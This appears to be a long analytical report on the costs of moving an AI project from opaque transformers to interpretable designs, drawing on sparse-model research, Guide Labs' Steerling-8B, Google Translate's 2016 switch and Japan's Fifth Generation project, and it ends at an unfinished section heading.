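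From later work, we have learned more about how interpretable these models are than about how to make them more efficient. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a commercial language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then checked the rule on text not used to write it. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, and 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 per cent or less in two dense ones. Sparsity helps a lot, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no simple explanation.

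The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still finds that sparse training needs substantially more computing and that tens of millions of nonzero weights remain a barrier. It gives no figure lower than the original estimate.

### Why chips gain little from scattered zeros

The chips that AI laboratories use get most of their speed from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion.

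Blocks are fast because the chip can use a number many times once it has fetched it from memory. Multiplying a 100 × 100 block of weights by a 100 × 100 block of signals takes a million multiplications but uses only 20,000 numbers, so each number takes part in 100 multiplications. If only ten of the weights are nonzero, scattered at random, just 1,000 of the million multiplications can affect the result, but the tensor cores still carry out all of them. A program could instead pick out the ten weights and fetch only the signals they need, but it would have to look up where each weight belongs and fetch up to 1,000 signals for 1,000 multiplications. Because it would use each signal only once, the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data.

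The H100's slower, general-purpose cores can skip zeros. Their peak speed is about 6 per cent of the tensor cores' (60 against 989 teraflops), so they should be faster once fewer than 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that they are faster only below 1 per cent.

Sara Hooker named the general problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that some good ideas in computing history looked like failures because there was no suitable machine for them, and that trying a different approach becomes more expensive as chips become more specialised. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to transformers, warning that chips made for them may lead researchers to neglect designs that would work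 better in the long run.

Six years after Hooker's essay, chips have circuits for sparse matrices, but those circuits are designed for a different kind of sparsity. Nvidia's sparse tensor cores require at least two zeros in every group of four weights. As *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains, the chip stores the other two weights with their positions and skips the rest, which can at most double its speed. A matrix with one nonzero weight in 1,000 meets this condition almost everywhere, but the chip still processes two places in every group of four, so it does 500 multiplications for each useful one. Gao and colleagues tried the format and usually gained less than the theoretical factor of two. The format is also harder to use in training, because the backward pass reads the same matrix along its other dimension, where the zeros no longer fit the pattern the chip requires.

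Software can make chips handle some sparsity patterns that their hardware doesn't directly support. In *SlideSparse*, Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) made Nvidia's sparse circuits work with milder patterns, such as two zeros in every eight weights, on chips as recent as the B200, with a speed-up of 1.33 times. They wanted the milder pattern because forcing half the weights of an existing dense model to zero cut its score on reasoning problems from 54 to 15 per cent. The main customers for sparse hardware want to make dense models a little cheaper, so the hardware has developed to suit them.

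This is good evidence for Hooker's argument, but luck only partly explains why the dense design won. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip built for scattered zeros could not match one built for blocks, because the extra wiring it needs to carry any weight to any multiplier takes up space that could hold more multipliers. Block multiplication would therefore have had an advantage on any chip, though perhaps a much smaller one.

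Researchers can also influence what hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms and software for hardware that is not yet widely available, partly to create a market for it. A small laboratory has little such influence because a manufacturer is unlikely to design a chip for models that nobody runs. A consolidated project would be a large enough customer to order the chip while developing the models for it. Its gain would depend on how much of the penalty is due to existing chips.

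### Separating the chip penalty from the design penalty

Gao and colleagues do not divide their estimate in this way, so the following example rests on assumptions. It starts with a dense model that has 1 billion weights and assumes that a sparse model of equal ability needs 300 times as much computing, a figure within their range. It also assumes that the sparse model needs this much because it has 300 times as many weights and the chip multiplies all of them, including the zeros, and that both models learn from the same number of tokens. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, as in the sparsest models, the sparse model has 300 billion weights, of which 300 million are nonzero.

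Training takes six operations per weight for each token: two to run the model, two to pass the error back through the layers, and two to work out how each weight should change. On a hypothetical chip that skips every zero without extra work, running the sparse model would take only 2 × 300 million = 0.6 billion operations per token, fewer than the dense model needs.

Training would improve much less. The method must calculate a change for every weight, including those at zero, because any of them might need to become nonzero again. That takes 2 × 300 billion = 600 billion operations. The other four operations per weight are needed only for nonzero weights. The network starts out dense and loses its weights gradually over the first half of training, so on average about a quarter of them are nonzero. This adds 4 × 300 billion × 0.25 = 300 billion operations, for a total of 900 billion.

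| Billions of operations per token | Running | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 2 | 6 |
| Sparse model, chip multiplies zeros | 600 | 1,800 |
| Sparse model, perfect chip | 0.6 | 900 |
| **Penalty due to the chip** | **1,000 times** | **2 times** |
| **Penalty due to the design and its training method** | **0.3 times** | **150 times** |

The two penalties in each column multiply to 300. In this example, new chips could make a sparse model cheap to run but would only halve the cost of training it. A project that spent its money on new chips, believing its inherited hardware caused the whole penalty, would still be unable to train a frontier sparse model.

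The figures for running the model depend heavily on the share of nonzero weights. If it were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the design penalty would be 3 instead of 0.3, and the chip penalty would be 100. A real chip would also be less efficient than the perfect one. If we also assume that the extra wiring makes each useful multiplication ten times as expensive, a sparse model with one in 1,000 weights nonzero would cost three times as much to run as the dense one.

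Better software for the inherited chips could help before new ones arrived. The general-purpose cores match the tensor cores' speed when about 1 per cent of the multiplications are useful, so a useful multiplication on them takes roughly as long as 100 on the tensor cores. At that rate, running the sparse model would take the equivalent of 60 billion operations, which is 30 times as many as the dense model needs instead of 300 times.

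The large training penalty comes from one way of finding a sparse network, and a better way might remove much of it. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which zeroed weights might become nonzero again, or checking them only occasionally, and they consider the problem tractable. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) offers some support from outside interpretability research. It finds that, at the best level of sparsity, sparse models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text match dense models while using an eighth to a tenth of the training operations. This suggests that sparsity need not be wasteful in itself, although these models did not have to be interpretable and the saving requires a chip that can skip zeros.

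A project that switched would have to tackle the chip penalty and the training penalty differently. It could remove the chip penalty by paying for new chips, given several years and a willing manufacturer. Removing the training penalty requires research that might fail, although much of it could be done on small models with the chips the project already has.

### Linking a sparse model to an inherited one

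OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around the inefficiency, which are to find more efficient methods of training for interpretability or to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. The second would let a project use the dense models it inherits, which are the most expensive part of its inheritance.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and connected it at each layer to an already trained dense model, using "bridges" that translate the dense model's internal signals into the sparse model's and back. During training, they also ran hybrids that began in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other, and penalised them when their predictions differed from the dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to do its calculations in an order that corresponds to the dense model's.

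They tested the result on text that opened with a double quotation mark, using a dense and a sparse model with four layers each. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of mark to its value for a single mark, then carried the change across a bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

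The researchers call these results preliminary. A sparse partner for an entire frontier model would face the same training penalty, so they suggest building one for a narrow but important subject such as deception. That would be after-the-fact interpretability, and it would give a project another reason to keep its opaque model.

A project could instead modify the model it inherits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training a dense model so that its attention operations use fewer connections while maintaining its performance. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the new circuits overlapped with the original ones by only 40 to 50 per cent. The simpler circuits therefore describe the retrained model and are an unreliable guide to the original, which is a problem only if the project keeps using the original.

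### Steerling-8B and built-in concepts

Another family of designs leaves the weights dense and makes the model's output pass through concepts that people can name. The idea comes from image recognition, where a system might have to identify a bird from concepts such as "wings" and "beak". Such systems often do much worse than ordinary ones, partly because people chose the concepts in advance and left out some that the system needed. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, got better results by extracting the concepts from an existing opaque model and having a second model name them, so an inherited model can supply the concepts for a more legible successor.

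In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a language model of this type with 8 billion weights, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents as the first inherently interpretable one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that labels passages of text with them, then labelled over a trillion tokens. Most of the model is an ordinary dense transformer. Just before the output, an extra module splits the transformer's final list of numbers into known concepts from the library, unknown concepts that the model found for itself, and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is exactly the sum

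score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

If "Paris" has a score of 5.0, the known concepts might contribute 3.0, the unknown ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. A user can see which known concepts made up the 3.0 and strengthen or suppress one of them to change what the model writes.

This design adds far less overhead than weight sparsity. The module accounts for 4 per cent of the model's weights and would account for under 1 per cent at the size of a frontier model. Guide Labs trained the model in about three weeks on 320 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020. The model also differs from most in using diffusion, which fills in blanks within blocks of text instead of writing one token after another. Existing chips were good enough, at least at this size, even though *Beyond Moore's Law* had named text diffusion as the sort of idea that might suffer because chips suit other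 models.

On seven standard tests Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 for six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of using less computing. Madsen and colleagues ran a better test, training the same network with and without the module for many small models over a thousandfold range of computing. They found a small penalty that stayed the same as the models grew, while most measures of interpretability improved. In the smallest models, however, the module was larger than the rest of the network, which complicates the result. Steerling-8B also used less than half a per cent of the computing that *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4, so the penalty could still be different at the frontier.

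The overhead is low partly because much of the system remains opaque. The concepts account for about 88 per cent of the model's output by Madsen and colleagues' measure, but that includes the unknown concepts, which have no names. In the example, 4.5 of the 5.0 would count as explained, although only 3.0 comes from concepts in the library. The dense transformer underneath also determines which concepts are active. A user can learn that a concept such as "European capitals" raised the score of "Paris", but not how the network selected that concept. Scientist AI also leaves this step unexplained.

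A consolidated project could adopt this design with its present chips, most of its software and nearly all of its staff's skills. It would have to label its data and, if it followed Guide Labs' method, retrain its models from scratch. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the unexplained remainder to force everything through the concepts, but the model became so much less able that they put it back. Guide Labs has to compare its model with those of competitors. A project without competitors would be freer to accept a weaker model if its managers thought removing the remainder was worth the loss of ability.

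## Whether staff hold a project to the methods they know: Google Translate's change to neural networks

A project can buy new chips for a new design, but researchers who have spent their careers on transformers may still steer it towards transformers when something else would serve it better. Google Translate's engineers, however, spent ten years on one method and then dropped it in less than a year. They also had a lot to lose by switching. Kyunghyun Cho, one of the academics behind the new method, told Communications of the ACM that Google had dominated progress in machine translation with the old one.

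### From phrase tables to a neural network

Google launched Translate in 2006 using phrase-based translation. A program compared many texts that existed in two languages and built a table of phrases, each with its possible translations and their probabilities. To translate a new sentence, the system cut it into phrases, looked them up and tried different combinations and word orders. A separate language model estimated how likely each word was to follow the four before it, so the system could favour combinations that read like normal text. Dean (2026), in *Google Translate is turning 20!*, recalls that this model had learned from trillions of words.

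Suppose the system has to translate the Spanish "casa blanca". The table gives "house" for "casa" with a probability of 0.7 and "white" for "blanca" with a probability of 0.8. The language model gives "white house" a probability of 0.01 and "house white" 0.0001, and the system halves the score of any translation that changes the word order. The candidates score

white house: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0028

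house white: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.000056

and "white house" wins by a factor of 50. Real systems combined more scores than this and gave each a different weight.

The new system replaced the phrase table with a neural network, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. An eight-layer encoder turns the whole source sentence into lists of numbers. An eight-layer decoder then writes the translation one piece of a word at a time, using attention to find the relevant parts of the source. The network was recurrent, meaning that it read words in order; the transformer came a year later. Basic training on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences took about six days on 96 Nvidia chips.

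Wu and colleagues compared the network with the system Google was then using. For each pair of languages, they took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites and asked people fluent in both languages to grade three translations of each sentence, one by the network, one by the existing system and one by a human translator. Grades ran from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation.

| Translation | Human | Neural | Phrase-based | Share of the gap closed |
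|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the old system and the human translators the network closed. Google described the result as a 60 per cent reduction in errors, which is a little misleading because the raters graded whole sentences and did not count errors. The sentences were also fairly simple, and raters saw them out of context. But the network scored higher than the old system in all six comparisons.

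### How Google made the change

*The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes the change from inside the company. The idea of using neural networks came from Google Brain, a research group separate from Translate. Quoc Le, who worked at Google Brain, had shown in 2014 that a network could translate short sentences. In February 2016 two of the group's leaders, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, told Macduff Hughes, the director of Translate, that they wanted to replace code that hundreds of engineers had written over a decade. Hughes thought it might take three years, but Dean thought they could do it by the end of the year.

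A month later they tested the network on translation between English and French. It beat the old system by seven points on BLEU, a standard score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Hughes said that Translate had not managed half that improvement in four years, and in mid-March he suspended all projects on the old system. By April the neural team had grown from three people to more than 30, many of them from Translate.

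Google moved Chinese-to-English translation to the network in September, and by November it was using the network for much of its traffic between English and eight other languages. The change took nine months, a quarter of the time Hughes had estimated. A planner who relied on the specialists' forecast would have greatly overestimated how long the switch would take, though the specialists had good reason for doubt because they knew of many failed attempts.

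The phrase-based code stayed in use for more than two years after Hughes had stopped its development. Phones without an internet connection relied on it until June 2018, when Google began to release neural versions small enough to run on the phone (Cattiau, 2018).

Much of what the Translate engineers knew was still useful, because it was about translation rather than phrase tables. They knew, for example, that users often type odd fragments instead of full sentences, and they found out how long a delay people would tolerate. Ten years of collected translations became training data for the network. At the party for the September launch, engineers from both teams seemed pleased, although one team's life's work was going to be retired.

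Several things made the change easier than it might be elsewhere. The old method had almost stopped improving, and both teams accepted the tests that showed the new one was better. The people who proposed the change had skills that it would not make obsolete. Google could supply 2,000 extra processors within ten days. It also had its own new chips, without which the network would have been too slow for public use. Engineers whose national industry builds only one kind of reactor, or workers whose jobs a law protects, may have more reason to resist a change of method.

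Competition also helped push Google off its inherited method. The Chinese company Baidu published a paper on neural translation in 2015 and another, with a design much like Google's, in June 2016, which made the Google team more eager to launch. Eric Lehman of Google later wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that with deep learning "past advantages were sort of wiped out" and that a small start-up still beat the new translator on benchmarks. A consolidated project would have no domestic rivals to push it, so it would have a greater need for an internal group like Google Brain, with its own budget and a director willing to listen to it.

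### The more accurate system was harder to inspect

When the phrase-based system produced a strange translation, an engineer could look up the phrase pairs it had used and compare their scores with those of the alternatives. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) calls neural systems "much less interpretable" and says the reason they choose a word is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values".

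Koehn and Knowles also found that the older phrase-based systems' mistakes were easier to notice. They trained both kinds of system on one type of text and tested them on another. Given the German for "Look around you", a phrase-based system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which obviously leaves two words untranslated. A neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is good English but has the wrong meaning, and a reader who knew no German would have no reason to suspect it.

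Specialists used some of their knowledge of the old system to examine the new one. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) used what they knew about the weaknesses of phrase-based translation to choose difficult English sentences for testing both systems. The tests could show which sentences the network got wrong, but the researchers found it harder to explain why than with earlier systems.

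The old system was not completely transparent either. *Deep Learning is Eating Software* (Warden, 2017) argues that replacing large programs with networks involves no real loss of control, since often no one person understood the whole program anyway. That is a fair point about the program as a whole, but an engineer could still trace a single bad translation through the old system, which matters most to someone investigating a particular failure.

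Google's staff gave up a method they knew well to get better translations, and accepted a less legible system in return. A project that chose interpretable designs might have to ask its staff to accept worse performance in return for a more legible system. If Google had gone back to phrase tables to understand its translations, the ratings would have fallen by 0.3 to 0.57 points on the six-point scale, and no test it used would have shown any benefit. The case is good evidence that experts will abandon their own method for one that performs better, but it gives little reason to expect them to accept one that performs worse.

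Legibility does not always require giving up this much. Zhang, Luan and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation with Explicit Phrase Alignment*, made neural translators match phrases in the output to phrases in the source, as the old systems did. This made the process easier to interpret without reducing quality, and let users require particular words in the translation. Engineers would have little reason to object to this change. But the network that chose between the phrases remained opaque.

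### How narrow AI research has become

Translate's managers could draw on a group that had kept working on neural networks while most of the field ignored them. Whether a consolidated project could find similar groups today depends partly on how varied AI research still is. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) sorted AI papers from an online archive into more than 500 topics. On two of their three measures, topic diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing. A project built from company laboratories would therefore start with the narrower part of the field.

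Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, extended the record to 2025 with 7.2 million computer science papers. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and measured how unevenly the field's attention was spread over them, using a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every word gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single word gets it all. The coefficient barely changed from 1990 to 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40 to over 55 per cent. Researchers changed subfield roughly 919,000 times, and 54 per cent of those moves were into AI.

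These figures show that computer scientists are increasingly working on the same subjects, but they may not be using the same designs. Two papers about transformers may propose completely different ways to improve them, and a paper proposing a replacement would probably still use the word "transformer". Lu and colleagues also found that AI was producing more new ideas than other parts of computer science, and losing fewer old ones. Measures based on words have other problems. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI, but warns that some of the growing similarity between biomedical papers comes from standard formats and boilerplate.

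*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that by 2024, papers about language models made up more than 60 per cent of papers at the main language conferences, but only around 20 per cent at the main machine learning conferences. Many of the other 80 per cent will have used some kind of deep learning. Still, a project that recruited from universities as well as the largest companies would have more people to choose from than the Gini coefficient might suggest.

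Some evidence also suggests that people keep working on familiar problems after they adopt a new tool. In software engineering, *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) found that more than nine in ten papers from the large language model period addressed problems that researchers had already studied in the earlier deep-learning period. If the same happened with an interpretable design, a project's researchers might spend their time making it do what transformers already do and neglect the uses where its legibility would help most.

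### Hiring, testing and judging proposals

Expertise could bias a project, beginning with hiring, even if nobody deliberately defended their own work. If the project wanted people who had trained very large models, nearly all the candidates would have trained transformers, because hardly anybody has had the money to train anything else at that scale. Mike Schuster, who led the neural translation team, published a paper on neural networks in 1997 that hardly anyone cited for 15 years. A committee that judged candidates by their citations probably wouldn't have picked him for the work that later replaced Google's old system.

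The tests that experts trust can also favour what they already do. Wu and colleagues tried an extra stage of training that rewarded the network directly for a high BLEU score. When they combined eight networks, the extra stage raised the score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human ratings went from 4.46 to 4.44. Because they had the human ratings as a second test, they could see that the higher score did not mean better translations, and they left the stage out when they trained on Google's own data. A project that tested only how well its models performed would have no similar check on legibility. Rejecting a readable design that performed slightly worse would look sensible each time, so the project would always do it.

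Reviewers may be a subtler problem, because they can turn down an unfamiliar proposal without being prejudiced against it. Suppose proposals are worth 50 on average, and a project funds those it expects to be worth at least 70. A reviewer who knows the subject well gives 90 per cent weight to a proposal's apparent value and 10 per cent to the average. Outside that subject, the same reviewer is less sure and gives each half the weight. Two proposals that both look worth 80 then get different estimates:

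familiar: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77

unfamiliar: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65

The project funds the familiar proposal and rejects the other, which would have had to look worth 90 to be funded. This caution is reasonable for a single decision, but if all the reviewers know the same subject, the project will seldom learn whether the unfamiliar proposals were any good.

Lu and colleagues found that computer science reviewers' stated confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale across 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025. They suspect that more reviewers are newcomers and that more papers use AI methods outside a reviewer's own field. So a reviewer may find a transformer paper unfamiliar too, and the bias may not always favour the dominant design.

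Lu and colleagues also simulated a rule, now in force at several large conferences, that those who submit more papers must review more. Their simulation has 100 scientists, five of whom submit about ten times as many papers as the others. At the strongest setting, those five scientists' share of the reviewing rises from 5 per cent to about a third, and the accepted papers cluster around their tastes. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by hand and offer the result only as an illustration. A consolidated project that let its most productive researchers judge all new proposals could have the same problem, and scientists it turned down would have no other large laboratory in the country to try.

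### The interpretability researchers a project would inherit

A merger would also bring in people who want to understand these systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from existing staff who changed subject, which suggests that researchers at a leading laboratory can move to safety work fairly quickly. Only part of that work is interpretability, though, and it does not require a new kind of model.

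Most interpretability researchers are experts in reading transformers, so they too have skills that a different design could make less useful. But they know better than most what makes a network hard to read. Interpretability researchers at OpenAI developed the weight-sparse transformers. In a merged project, such researchers might do what Google Brain did for Translate and propose a replacement from outside the main development team. They could also write the missing tests, for example by measuring how many connections a person must follow to explain an answer. Managers might not give up any performance for a better result on those tests.

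### Whether AI researchers would reduce the dependence on staff

AI systems might eventually weaken the influence of specialist staff. A person needs years to become an expert in a new design and has a reputation to protect. Many copies of an AI system could in principle study the new design at once, and they would lose no standing if that design replaced the old one.

AI systems already do much of the routine work. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that the share had been 25 per cent in 2024. But writing code is different from deciding what to build. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains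 partly to AI systems that help to develop their successors, but said human oversight would remain essential (Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026).

OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, AI agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A project that switched to a new architecture would need a lot of new code of this kind. On these figures, agents would help least with some of the work that makes switching expensive, though their success rate is rising fast.

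Meanwhile, progress on the inherited design may be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. If agents doubled the speed of work on transformers but made work on an unfamiliar design only 1.2 times as fast, a design that used to improve as quickly as transformers would improve at 60 per cent of their rate. If agents helped equally with both, the relative pace would stay the same. METR's and OpenAI's figures do not compare familiar designs with unfamiliar ones, so they cannot be used to tell which of these is happening.

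Agents may repeat their makers' habits, partly because they learned from a scientific literature in which deep learning dominates. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that they will favour well-known methods and highly cited papers. Language models also tend to give a narrower range of answers than their training data contains. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews the evidence for this and identifies the later stages of training as the main cause. If a thousand agents are copies of one model, their proposals may be much less varied than those of a thousand people.

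On the other side, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes the agents it studied as methodologically diverse, although it also cites experiments in which people who brainstormed with a language model had less varied ideas. Choosing among established methods in social science is also easier than inventing a new kind of AI. Whether AI researchers would keep a project on transformers or lead it away from them is therefore conjecture.

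A project could test this with fairly little work. It could give the same agents matching tasks on a small transformer and a small model of another design, and measure how much worse they did on the second. It could also ask them to propose designs, both with and without an instruction to make the system legible. If they proposed good alternatives only when given that instruction, the outcome would depend on the people instructing them, who for now would be the same specialists.

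## A state project that chose logic programming: Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) committed public money to the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan to build computers that reason from written facts and rules. MITI did so before anyone could test whether this new method was better, whereas Google's engineers changed their method after such a test. People can read the facts and rules, so this is a rare case of a state choosing something close to an interpretable design and paying for it on a large scale.

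### A deliberate break with existing computers

Planning took three years and more than a hundred meetings, according to an account by project researcher Koichi Furukawa reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). The planning committee considered scientific supercomputers and better workstations, but chose machines with many processors working in parallel and a logic programming language to link the hardware to the software. The planners wanted to abandon the von Neumann design used in most computers, in which a processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out in order. They aimed to build a prototype with a thousand processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences, or steps of reasoning, per second.

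The project's planners chose logic programming for reasons other than legibility. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) recalled that Japan had caught up with foreign computer makers, and that MITI wanted to refute the accusation that the country only exploited imported knowledge. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the research, thought logic could connect parallel hardware with programs that use human knowledge. Rivalry between states pushed the Japanese government away from an inherited design, although it might lead a consolidated AI project to keep one.

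MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, and eight competing computer companies lent it researchers, mostly for three years each. Hardly any of them can have been experts in Prolog, the main logic programming language, since Furukawa says nobody had done systematic research based on it before the project began. A state can evidently staff a project for a method that few people know. But the companies kept their own products and most of their engineers. In 1984 ICOT had 50 researchers and wanted 100, and the companies were reluctant to lend more. "We need products for our customers before the 1990s", a Fujitsu official said in a newspaper report that Laws (1984) summarises in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project*.

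The project ran for 11 years in the end. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. The budget was large for basic research but not for the computer industry, where IBM spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982 alone.

### Two facts, a rule and a question

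In an ordinary program, the programmer writes instructions for the computer to carry out. In a logic program, the programmer writes statements, and the computer looks for a way to answer questions from them. Here are two facts and a rule about a heating plant:

1. The pump feeds the tank.
2. The tank feeds the boiler.
3. X can starve Z if X feeds Y and Y feeds Z.

An engineer asks what can starve the boiler. Prolog works backwards from the question:

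- Rule 3 fits if Z is the boiler. The program now needs an X and a Y such that X feeds Y and Y feeds the boiler.
- It tries fact 1 for the first half, which makes X the pump and Y the tank.
- The second half now reads "the tank feeds the boiler". That is fact 2, so the answer is the pump.
- If the engineer asks for more answers, the program goes back and tries fact 2 for the first half. Then X is the tank and Y is the boiler, and it would need the boiler to feed itself. No fact says so, and the search ends.

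The engineer may notice that the program left out the tank, which would also starve the boiler if it were empty. The steps show that this happened because rule 3 covers only supplies that pass through something else. Adding a fourth line, "X can starve Z if X feeds Z", corrects the mistake without changing anything the program already got right, but engineers can't repair a neural network by finding the faulty line.

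This kind of legibility weakens as programs grow. If ten statements could match at each step, there are a million possible chains of six steps. A person can check the one chain that led to an answer, but when the program finds no answer, the explanation is that a million chains failed, and the missing statement could belong to any of them. A complete record of the search would be of little use, because at 100 million steps a second, the planners' minimum target, someone reading one step every second would need more than three years to read one second of the machine's work.

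### Speed and readability: from Prolog to KL1

Prolog could not describe several processes running at once and exchanging results, which a machine with hundreds of processors needs. ICOT's researchers therefore turned to newer languages, including one Shapiro had developed while visiting the institute. In these "committed choice" languages, each rule starts with a test, called a guard. When several rules could apply, the machine runs the first one whose guard succeeds and discards the rest. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a simpler language of this type, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1.

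Committed choice means the processors don't have to keep track of every alternative, but it also removes the automatic search. If the machine in the heating example committed to fact 2 at the start, it would reach the dead end and could not go back to find the pump, even though that answer follows from the statements. Programmers who wanted a search had to write it themselves. If two guards succeeded, the choice could also depend on which finished first, so the same program might behave differently on different runs.

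*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) suggests that the researchers called KL1 a "kernel" language because they hoped to recover Prolog's search later, but KL1 kept its basic character until the project ended. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, a 1992 assessment for ICOT, David Warren objected that programs of this type offer "no declarative view of the problem". People could no longer read them as a list of true statements about a heating plant, only as a description of what the processes do. Warren's own group at Bristol University had built a language that kept both Prolog's search and the core of KL1, so the loss was avoidable, at least by 1992.

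KL1 was still easier to reason about than many parallel languages. Another evaluator, in *Report on ICOT*, praised it for making it easy to avoid synchronisation errors, such as one processor using a result before another has finished producing it. But ICOT had given up part of what made logic programs readable, even though it had no customers to lose. It set targets for processors and inferences per second, but none for how easily a person could follow a program. The merged project in *AI 2027* makes a similar trade when it returns to an unreadable architecture to gain capability.

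### The inference machines

ICOT first built a single-user workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), and wrote its whole operating system in an extended form of Prolog. The designers aimed for 20,000 to 30,000 inferences per second. The institute then connected PSI processors to make a parallel prototype. The 16-processor version that the project showed at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States was about the size of two refrigerators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). The Japanese team said its 64-processor version was too heavy to bring.

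Five different Parallel Inference Machines (PIM) followed, because ICOT wanted to compare ways of connecting processors. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their largest configurations:

| Machine | Processors | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 groups of eight, each group sharing a memory |
| PIM/m | 256 | Grid of separate processors |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 groups of eight, joined by a central switch |
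| PIM/k | 16 | One group with two levels of fast local memory |
| PIM/i | 16 | Two groups of eight |

The processors had special instructions for operations that logic programs use constantly, such as following a chain of references to find a variable's value. ICOT wrote the operating system, PIMOS, entirely in KL1. For a simple program that joins lists, ICOT's demonstration notes, *Parallel Inference System*, give a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 KL1 steps per second for each processor and about 250 million for the full PIM/p.

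Warren credited the project with more than 100 million inferences per second, compared with at best 40,000 for Prolog when the project began. This was a 2,500-fold increase, though Warren added that a KL1 inference does slightly less than a Prolog one. The gains extended beyond toy programs, with ICOT's theorem prover running 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. The project had reached the lower end of its speed target with about half the planned number of processors.

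### What ICOT could show in 1992

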